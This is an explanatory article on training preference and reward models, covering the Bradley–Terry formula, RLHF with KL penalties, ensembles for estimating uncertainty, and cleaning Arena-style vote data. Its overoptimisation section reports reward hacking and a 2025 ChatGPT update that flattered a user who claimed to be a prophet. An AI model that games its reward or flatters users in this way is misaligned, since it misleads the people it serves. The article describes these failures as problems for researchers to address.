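# Training models to predict human preference votes, and using ensembles to make them more reliable

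## What a preference model predicts and what it is used for

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would choose. It learns from votes, which are records of one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt (the request a user typed into an AI system). Developers use preference models in place of human judges to train or compare AI systems, mainly because human judgement is slow and expensive and a network can score far more answers than a panel of people could read. An ensemble is a group of preference models that all score the same answers. People build ensembles because a single preference model can be badly wrong without any sign of it.

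The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Lambert (2025) gives an example of the kind of choice people vote on. Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets. The other is looser and plays on the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new. Neither poem is correct in the way that an answer about who is president can be correct. A reader who picks the second poem casts one vote for it, but the next reader might well pick the first, so it is useful to predict a probability, for example that 60% of readers would choose the second poem.

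### From text to a single number

A preference model usually starts out as a transformer language model. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so after the last layer, the last token's list carries information about the whole text. An ordinary language model uses that list to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

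The network gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A pretrained model can continue a text but is not very good at conversation. When Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pretrained model, it produced George W. Bush's name and then loosely related fragments about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Further training of this sort, on a smaller and more targeted set of examples, is called fine-tuning.

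To make a preference model, developers attach a small layer to a pretrained network, then fine-tune it on votes. The layer multiplies each number in the last token's list by a weight and adds up the results to give one number, the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, added a layer like this to a finished chat model with 72 billion parameters (another word for weights) and trained it on pairs of answers that people had compared. The input is the prompt together with one answer, so each goldfish poem gets its score separately. Starting from a pretrained network matters a great deal because it can already represent rhyme, tone and jokes about fish, and only has to learn from the votes what people like.

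### The Bradley–Terry model

Two scores still have to become a probability. The standard way to do it is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Chess ratings rest on the same formula with a different scale. If answer A has score $s_A$ and answer B has score $s_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

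The difference $s_A - s_B$ is called the margin, and the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns it into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

The formula makes the strong assumption that people judge every answer to a prompt on one scale of quality. If 73% of readers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score margin is 1, so the margin between A and C is 2 and the formula predicts that 88% prefer A to C. In a real group, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when each individual's preferences are consistent, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

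The formula also ignores how two answers look side by side. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that when the formula is applied to images, the preference depends on the quality of each image alone and not on any interaction between them. Yet a long answer may look thorough next to a careless one but padded next to a concise one. In exchange for ignoring such interactions, developers can score an answer on its own, which most of the uses below require. A pairwise model takes in both answers together, so it can capture these interactions but cannot score one answer alone.

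Since only the margin between two scores counts, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the whole formula as a local approximation and not as a claim that human values really are single numbers. That seems right. A preference model also predicts which answer people will choose, which is not always the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a voter may favour an answer because its length makes it look helpful, or because it sounds confident, even when it is wrong. A model that predicts votes perfectly would reproduce these biases.

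### What developers do with the scores

The most direct use of a preference model is to predict votes. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A preference model trained on such votes can estimate how a new system would fare before any voter has tried it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of a chat model in live use, uses two preference models, one that scores single answers and one that compares pairs, to estimate how often each new version would win.

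Errors matter more once the scores decide which answers people get. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the preference model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. The method is simple, and it works well enough that, according to Lambert, expensive "Pro" versions of chat products often use related techniques.

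The third use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made preference models famous. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it can follow instructions. They then collect votes and train a preference model on them. Finally, they have the language model, now called the policy, write answers to many prompts, and they score the answers with the preference model. They adjust the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A preference model used this way is called a reward model, and its score is called the reward.

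Left alone, this last step can carry the policy a long way from the sensible model it started as. Developers keep track of the distance with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{average over answers } y \text{ from } \pi \text{ of } \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

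If a policy can give only two answers, and training moves it from giving each half the time to giving them 90% and 10% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.37. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. Best-of-n sampling also moves away from the starting policy, with a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and only about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

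In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the original model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. One extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. With a small penalty, a small error in the reward can therefore largely determine which answers the policy gives.

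### When the score stops tracking quality

Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, means training a policy to raise its score past the point where true quality starts to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised policy scores well even on new prompts, but the score doesn't quite measure what was wanted. In April 2025, for example, an update to the model behind ChatGPT made it so flattering that it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert thinks votes can contribute to such behaviour when they give too much weight to supportive answers and too little to accurate ones.

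The effect is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the true quality of the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its scores as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and then optimised policies against the trained models. As optimisation continued, the true score first rose and then fell, with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

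For best-of-n, the true score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). The curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and increasing n past that point gives worse answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The KL penalty helped less than one might hope. In their experiments it acted much like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. The experiment used no human votes, so it is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak lies with real people.

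Overoptimisation is partly due to luck. If each score is true quality plus some random error, the highest of many scores tends to go to an answer with a lucky error. When quality and error both follow bell curves of equal width, half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck, on average. But Gao and colleagues show that this kind of error would slow the gains in true quality, never reverse them. For true quality to fall, there must be a different and more harmful kind of error, for instance because the policy has reached kinds of answers for which a higher score no longer means higher quality.

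More votes help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of votes and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Divergence beyond about $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation, and ten times as many votes raise $\log M$ by only about 2.3. The paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from Arena and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the public, fit the formula closely. Solving the problem by collecting more votes would therefore be expensive, and it would be useful to know where a preference model is likely to be wrong.

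### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone fetching drinks for two colleagues has to guess, without asking, whether each wants tea or coffee. One is an old friend who takes tea about half the time and coffee the other half, with no known pattern. The other started work this morning. The best guess for each is a 50% chance of tea, but a week of watching the newcomer might show that they never drink coffee, whereas another week of watching the friend would reveal nothing new.

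Uncertainty about the friend is aleatoric. In preference models, aleatoric uncertainty comes from the votes themselves, because people differ or choose inconsistently. Uncertainty about the newcomer is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a standard introduction, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) link the distinction's growing importance to practical applications and safety requirements. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because what counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. If a preference model had information about who was voting, it could predict some of the variation that otherwise looks random.

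A single preference model's scores do not distinguish between these cases. The model may give the two goldfish poems equal scores because readers are split, or because it learned from no votes on anything similar and the scores are close to arbitrary. Either way, the prediction is 50%. Similarly, a high score on a strange answer might reflect thousands of relevant votes or none. Reward models of the usual kind "provide no uncertainty" (Hahami et al.).

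The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of several models, called members, instead of a single model. The members learn from the same votes, or from different random samples of them, but start from different random settings. An ensemble gives a rough picture of epistemic uncertainty, which *Machine Learning* (2025) describes as uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. The members should make similar predictions where the votes determine the answer, but their predictions should scatter where the votes leave it open, because each member generalizes differently. The spread of their predictions is called their disagreement. Christiano and colleagues were already using it in 2017, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic ETH Zurich comparison of methods, describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate the uncertainty of reward models.

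The spread of an ensemble's predictions gives information that their average does not. Suppose both members of a two-member ensemble give the forgetful goldfish a 50% chance, while in a second ensemble one member gives it 10% and the other 90%. The average is 50% in both cases, and the total variance of the vote is 0.25 (counting a vote for the forgetful goldfish as 1 and a vote for the couplets as 0). *RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to split this total into an epistemic part, which is the variance of the members' predictions, and an aleatoric part, which is the average variance of the vote under each member's own prediction. In the first ensemble the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25, which looks like an evenly divided public. In the second they are 0.16 and 0.09, which looks like a gap in the training data.

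This depends on the members making different mistakes. They normally learn from much the same votes, often starting from the same pretrained network, so if the voters were biased toward long answers, every member may well learn that bias. The members would then agree on a wrong prediction, which is called a shared error, and the calculation above would give almost no epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles also need more computation than a single model, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the extra computation prohibitive for large language models that generate and score answers throughout training. To justify it, an ensemble has to do at least one of two things, and the evidence on each is separate. It has to predict better than a single model when a policy is searching for answers that score too high, or the disagreement among its members has to reveal which predictions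 are wrong.

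## Preparing the votes and finding out how noisy they are

A preference model that predicts 75% of votes correctly might be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how often people agree with each other. Before training a model, it helps to find out who cast the votes, what they were looking at and how predictable their votes are.

### Who judges and what they see

Anyone who visits Arena can write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and they see the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who describe the platform in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over scores because it is difficult to hold so many people to one grading standard. A vote for an answer therefore shows only that one person preferred it to the other answer to their own prompt. Chiang and colleagues expect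 most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, so the votes may not represent ordinary users very well.

Arena had counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026, but outsiders can download only a small part of them. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, released about 140,000 votes with the full conversations. LMSYS (2024) provided about 55,000 conversations for a Kaggle competition on predicting votes.

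Paid annotators usually follow written instructions, so their labels show which answer they thought fit the instructions better. A few annotators can produce a large number of labels. Chiang and colleagues compare Arena's first 243,000 conversations, which came from about 90,000 users, with a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which 143 people account for 338,704 conversations. The Anthropic annotators averaged more than 2,300 conversations each, compared with fewer than three per user on Arena, so one annotator's habits can noticeably affect the Anthropic data.

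The third source is another AI. To build the dataset *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected answers to each of 63,967 prompts from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read all four answers together and marked each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 255,864 marked answers and 340,025 pairs, far more than the human-labelled datasets in their comparison. A label in this dataset means that GPT-4 gave one answer higher marks, whether or not a person would have preferred it.

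*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a common way of turning these marks into votes. The top-scoring answer becomes the winner and a random one of the other three becomes the loser, which gives 61,100 training pairs. The votes don't record the gap between the two scores, which matters because GPT-4 often gave both answers the same score, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). In the datasets that paper examined, models did better on almost all benchmarks when trained without the pairs where an independent reward model disagreed with the vote.

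AI labels are cheap and consistent. In *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 samples, compared with nearly 80% for human annotators. But consistency can come from a shared bias. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. GPT-4 was both the judge for UltraFeedback and one of the 17 models that wrote the answers, so those labels may well favor GPT-4's answers. Combining human and AI judgment can work better than using either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) got closer to its reference labels with AI annotators under human guidance than with only AI or only human annotators.

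### How often people agree

Papers on preference training often put agreement between annotators at 60–75%. *DMoERM* (2024) gives this range and cites three papers from 2019 to 2023. In one of them, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the annotators' lack of expertise was not the main cause of disagreement. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest.

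Those figures leave out comparisons where somebody had no preference. Cui and colleagues kept ties in when they asked three students to judge 400 pairs, and any two of the students agreed on only 55–58% of them. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would give 33% agreement with three possible outcomes and 50% with two. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6%. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* reports over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people on a separate set of votes, mostly by graduate students, which is the same level as between people. Different treatment of ties probably explains much of the gap.

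Several newer agreement rates are higher than 75%, such as the nearly 80% in *TaP*. Chiang and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 79% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and on 90% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker Llama-2-13B. Agreement depends on the pairs being compared as much as on the people judging them, so a developer who applies the 60–75% range to a new dataset is mostly guessing.

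### The ceiling on accuracy

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from the population's preferences. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of voters would choose the same answer. A predictor then does best by always picking the majority's answer, which matches about 80% of votes. Two random voters both side with the majority with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both go against it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree on 68% of pairs. A model can therefore predict votes better than one voter's choice predicts another's, even if it has no information about quality that the voters lack.

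Accuracy ignores how confident a prediction was. Log loss takes this into account: it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual vote. It is lowest when the model says exactly 80%:

$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$$

A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69. Because the votes are noisy, even a perfect model would have a log loss of about 0.50, not zero. A model that reaches 0.55 has therefore made about three quarters of the possible improvement.

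Developers can measure how often voters agree and want to infer the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting votes. If two voters agree with probability $a$ and every pair they compare is equally contentious, the ceiling is $(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1})/2$. If voters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is just $a$, because the best predictor is always right about the unanimous pairs and right half the time about the others, which is also how often two voters agree. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two values.

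| Two voters agree on | Best accuracy, pairs equally contentious | Lowest log loss, pairs equally contentious | Best accuracy, pairs unanimous or evenly split | Lowest log loss, pairs unanimous or evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.59 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 68% | 80% | 0.50 | 68% | 0.44 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.44 | 73% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.35 | 80% | 0.28 |

Agreement of 73%, as in the summarisation project, puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. Real pairs vary a lot in how much annotators agree on them. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split 22 annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. To narrow the range, a developer needs several votes on each pair in a sample.

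### Careless errors and differences of taste

Careless errors and differences of taste call for different responses, even though the ceiling is the same whatever the reason for the disagreement. A person would take back a careless vote after a proper look, but people with different tastes would still disagree however carefully they read.

Chiang and colleagues tried to separate voters' mistakes from differences of taste by having graduate students judge 160 Arena comparisons again. The students spent three to five minutes on each and checked facts with a search engine. Ordinary voters agreed with the students on 73–83% of comparisons, about 5 to 10 points less than the students agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues attribute this gap mostly to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. The students disagreed with each other on 10–20% of comparisons, which Chiang and colleagues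 attribute mostly to prompts without a correct answer. On these figures, differences of taste account for at least as much disagreement as carelessness does.

Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions to annotators, the share of unanimous judgements about whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. Before the change, the annotators had presumably been answering slightly different questions.

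People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, and chose the same side 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If each person has a usual choice and makes it 80% of the time, they will repeat themselves on 68% of pairs, so even a model tailored to one person could not exceed 80% accuracy. The experiment was small, with 75 comparisons and a margin of error of at least 11 points, but close calls are still very likely to be the least stable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds the same pattern into its simulated annotators, who make more mistakes when two answers have similar scores.

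Differences of taste follow patterns too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of disagreement by hand and found that people often differed over length, layout, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. They often differed over length even though votes as a whole tend to favour long answers.

A majority vote works well when disagreement comes from carelessness. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. In the summarisation project, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The random errors that remain do fairly little harm to accuracy. If 10% of votes flip at random, an 80% preference for one response falls to 74%, so most votes still favour that response. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this by deliberately flipping labels, and found that reward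 models stayed accurate until too many labels were flipped, though their confidence changed.

If voters disagree because their tastes differ, taking the majority vote discards information about how divided they are. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one. With enough voters, the majority label is "short" every time, and a model trained on such labels learns to predict "short" with near-certainty instead of 60% probability. An ensemble would not help, because all its members would confidently agree, and splitting the variance as in the previous section would show little uncertainty of either kind.

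Discarding disputed pairs causes a similar problem. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. That is reasonable for a benchmark that states an explicit criterion for each comparison, but doing the same in a dataset of general preferences would leave the model with no examples of divided opinion.

A more ambitious approach is to model the voters as well as the answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the margin by a number $\sigma(x)$ that depends on information $x$ about the voter, such as age or other demographic details:

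$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma(x)(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If $\sigma = 1$ for every voter, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When the margin is 1, a voter chooses A 88% of the time if $\sigma = 2$, 50% if $\sigma = 0$, and 27% if $\sigma = -1$. Liu and colleagues learn the scores and the function $\sigma$ by adjusting each in turn, so that erratic voters count for less. They motivate the method with PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

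Liu and colleagues call $\sigma$ the voter's rationality. Their method assumes that all voters share one true ranking of the answers and follow it with varying reliability, so a careful reader who likes short answers, in a population that likes long ones, would look irrational or even adversarial. The method handles differences in reliability well, but it cannot represent real differences in taste. It also needs information about voters, and the main fields in LMArena's 2025 release identify the session but not the person.

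### From raw votes to training data

The first step is to decide how to handle ties. Dropping them is simple, but it removes the pairs that would teach a model that two answers can be equally good, so its margins tend to be too large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a tie can instead count as half a vote for each answer, which pulls the margin towards zero. A model that has to predict ties needs "tie" as a separate outcome.

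A vote of "both are bad" also expresses no preference, but it records that the voter found both answers poor, which a margin cannot represent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the 2025 release made for comparing models, gives this outcome the same value as a loss. Anyone who trained a preference model with that coding would record a loss for one answer when the voter had rejected both.

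The next step is to handle duplicates, which give some prompts and voters too much weight. Chiang and colleagues found Arena users who entered meaningless text or typed "hi" a hundred times. Long sessions are a less obvious form of repetition. On the newer Arena interface, a user can continue the conversation after voting, and the winning answer is included in the context given to the next two models. One session in the 2025 release has at least 118 votes. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, and LMArena used only those for most of its description of the newer data so that no session counted more than once.

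Developers then divide the data into a training set and a test set, and all votes on one prompt should go into the same set. In UltraFeedback, for example, each prompt has four answers, which make six possible pairs. If the training set shows that A beats B and B beats C, a model can get the test pair A and C right by remembering the scores of those answers, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy on new prompts. Near-identical prompts should be kept together for the same reason, and so should all votes from one Arena session, since later conversations contain text from earlier ones.

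The next check is for preferences that have little to do with content, such as a preference for longer answers. A quick test is to count how often the longer answer wins. If always picking the longer answer is right 62% of the time, a model with 65% accuracy may have learned little else. Formatting needs the same check, and LMArena's release includes counts of tokens and markdown elements (such as headings, lists and bold type) for this purpose. Arena's ranking of models changed when it controlled for length and markdown in 2024. In *VisionArena*, which collected votes on answers about images, style influenced votes especially strongly on open-ended tasks such as captions and humour.

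Developers may have reason to keep these effects. A longer answer may be better because it says more, and a model meant to predict votes needs to learn how people actually vote. The case for correction is much stronger for a reward model, because a policy trained against it can always write more. Either way, developers need to check for these effects before training, because a preference for longer answers can become an error that all the ensemble's members share, and their disagreement would not reveal it.

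Position is simpler, since it doesn't affect an answer's quality. If the site places answers at random, each side should win about half of the decisive votes, and any excess is bias. A model that scores each answer alone doesn't receive position as input, so the bias only adds noise to its training data. A pairwise model can learn the bias, and the usual remedy is to train it on every pair in both orders, with the label swapped to match.

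Finally, votes by different people on the same pair are all worth keeping, rather than removing as duplicates. If seven people out of ten chose A, the training target can be 0.7, which preserves the disagreement that a single label for A would lose. Arena's data contains almost no such cases, because its users write their own prompts and, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab, the same prompt almost never recurs for another pair of models. The ceiling for Arena votes therefore has to be estimated from new judgements. Asking two people about each of 500 randomly chosen pairs would measure their agreement to within about four percentage points, and asking more people about each pair would show whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few hard cases.

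## Training one preference model step by step

Once a developer has cleaned and divided the votes, a program trains the model in a loop. It takes a handful of votes, compares them with the model's predictions, changes the weights slightly and repeats with the next handful. The loop is easiest to follow with a single vote, so suppose a reader preferred the poem about the forgetful goldfish to the one in couplets.

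### From one vote to new weights

The program joins the prompt to each poem, making two texts, and adds markers that show where the user's words end and the answer begins. These markers should follow the format the starting model was trained on. The program splits both texts into tokens, pads the shorter one with filler tokens to match the longer one, and runs the transformer on each. It then takes the vector, or list of numbers, that the last layer produces for the last real token. The sample code in Lambert's textbook finds this token by counting the non-filler tokens. A bug here is easy to miss because the model still outputs a score when the program uses a filler token by mistake.

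Most programs also limit the length of each text. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, cut its texts at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words for the prompt and answer together. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of eight open reward models, allowed about 16,000 tokens, enough for most of its data. A low limit does harm because the model gets only the beginning of an answer that voters read in full.

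The small layer on top of the network, called a linear layer, then turns each vector into a score. Real vectors are long (2,048 numbers in the network that *OR Else* used), but two numbers are enough for an example. Say that the vector is $h_A = (2, 1)$ for the forgetful goldfish and $h_B = (0, 2)$ for the couplets, and that the layer's weights are $w = (0.5, 0.2)$. Then

$$s_A = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.2, \qquad s_B = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$$

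The margin is 0.8, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a 69% chance that a reader prefers the forgetful goldfish.

Now the program compares this prediction with the vote. Write $m$ for the score of the answer that won the vote minus the score of the other answer, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m)$$

which is the log loss from the previous section, for a single vote. The reader chose the forgetful goldfish, so the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the reader had chosen the couplets, $m$ would be −0.8 and the loss 1.17.

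Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the votes is a different goal from maximising their average log probability. Suppose 80% of readers prefer A and the model predicts a probability $p$ for A. The average probability of the votes is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, which is highest when $p = 1$, so a model trained to maximise it would learn to predict every majority preference with certainty.

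The gradient shows how the logarithm avoids this. It measures how much the loss changes when each score changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{winner}}} = -(1 - \sigma(m)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{loser}}} = 1 - \sigma(m)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so every vote pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with equal strength. That strength is the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. In the example, it is 0.31 after a vote for the forgetful goldfish and 0.69 after a vote for the couplets. If 80% of readers prefer A and the model predicts A with probability $p$, the average push on the margin is $0.8(1-p) - 0.2p = 0.8 - p$, which is zero when the model predicts exactly 80%.

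The force is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 when the vote contradicts a confident prediction. A careless vote on an obvious pair therefore pushes harder than almost any other vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the force as largest when the two scores are similar, which isn't quite right.

The program changes the scores by adjusting the weights that produce them. For the linear layer, the gradient is $-(1-\sigma(m))(h_{\text{winner}} - h_{\text{loser}})$. The program multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, far larger than in practice, a vote for the forgetful goldfish adds $0.1 \times 0.31 \times (2, -1)$ to the weights and changes them from (0.5, 0.2) to about (0.562, 0.169). A vote for the couplets would have moved the weights in the opposite direction.

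| | Before the vote | After a vote for the forgetful goldfish | After a vote for the couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the forgetful goldfish | 1.2 | 1.293 | 0.993 |
| Score of the couplets | 0.4 | 0.338 | 0.538 |
| Margin | 0.8 | 0.955 | 0.455 |
| Predicted probability for the forgetful goldfish | 69% | 72% | 61% |

The two scores change by different amounts because both depend on the same weights. If the answers' vectors were more similar, a vote for one answer could raise both scores, though it would raise the winner's more. In a real model, the program also works backwards through the transformer and adjusts the weights that produced the vectors. It averages the gradient over a batch of votes before each adjustment.

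### Pairs that look alike

The size of the change depends on both the model's error and the distance between the two vectors. If the poems' vectors had been half as far apart, the same error would have changed the linear layer's weights half as much and the margin only a quarter as much. This is awkward because the pairs that need the most care, such as a correct program and a copy with one bug, often have similar vectors.

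*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs. Among pairs on which the model was equally wrong, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the two vectors. Reasoning pairs had the closest vectors and got the weakest updates. The proposed fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance, so that pairs with similar vectors count for more.

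NormBT raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of two small models and two datasets. On reasoning pairs the gain was 3 to 8 points. The change adds little computation but is slightly sensitive to how it is implemented. When Xie and colleagues left out the running average, accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary loss. NormBT would also amplify noise wherever voters cannot really tell two similar answers apart. This is more of a problem with Arena votes than in a benchmark with clear winners.

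Other changes to the loss have a weaker record. Xie and colleagues tried label smoothing, which treats each vote as slightly less than certain, and two ways of using the recorded strength of a preference, but none gave consistent gains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several open reward models that started from the same 27-billion-parameter network, and the versions with modified losses all did worse on average than the original. All eight of its own models use the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss is a sensible default, and a developer will usually gain more by improving the votes than by changing the loss.

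### Scoring one answer at a time

The model in the example is a scorer that takes in one answer at a time, so the order of the answers cannot affect it. If it gives A a 69% chance against B, it gives B a 31% chance against A. *RewardUQ* sets out this symmetry formally. The model's rankings are also always consistent because they come from a single list of scores.

A scorer also uses little compute. It needs one pass through the network per answer, so 16 answers take 16 passes, and a developer can store the scores and reuse them. Scorers are therefore the usual choice for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives their sizes as 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

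This simplicity requires assuming a single scale of quality. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the voters compared. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the votes cover only the first two comparisons, the scorer ranks A first. If they cover only the last two, it ranks B first. A reward model can therefore become outdated when the policy starts to write different answers, even if nobody's taste has changed.

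*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ties as another limitation. Two equal scores give a prediction of 50%, which might mean that voters are split or that they would all call it a tie. There is an old remedy, a threshold $t$ that the margin has to clear before somebody casts a decisive vote:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(m - t), \quad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-m - t), \quad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{A wins}) - P(\text{B wins})$$

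Here $m$ is A's score minus B's. With a margin $m$ of 0.8 and a threshold $t$ of 0.4, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 23% and the other 17% are ties. Training can learn $t$ along with the scores. But with a single threshold, the chance of a tie depends only on the margin, although ties are surely more common between two answers that correctly name the capital of France than between two poems that are about equally good.

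### Comparing both answers at once

A pairwise classifier takes in the prompt and both answers as one text. Its last layer has three outputs instead of one, for "A wins", "B wins" and "tie", and it can have a fourth for "both are bad". The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing each result by their total. For example, outputs of 1.0, 0.2 and 0 become 55%, 25% and 20%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the voter's choice, which is 1.60 here if the voter chose a tie. This design suited the Kaggle competition that LMSYS ran on Arena votes, in which entrants had to predict all three outcomes.

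The classifier can learn that some prompts produce more ties than others, detect when one answer corrects a mistake in the other, and represent a cycle of preferences. These are advantages for predicting votes.

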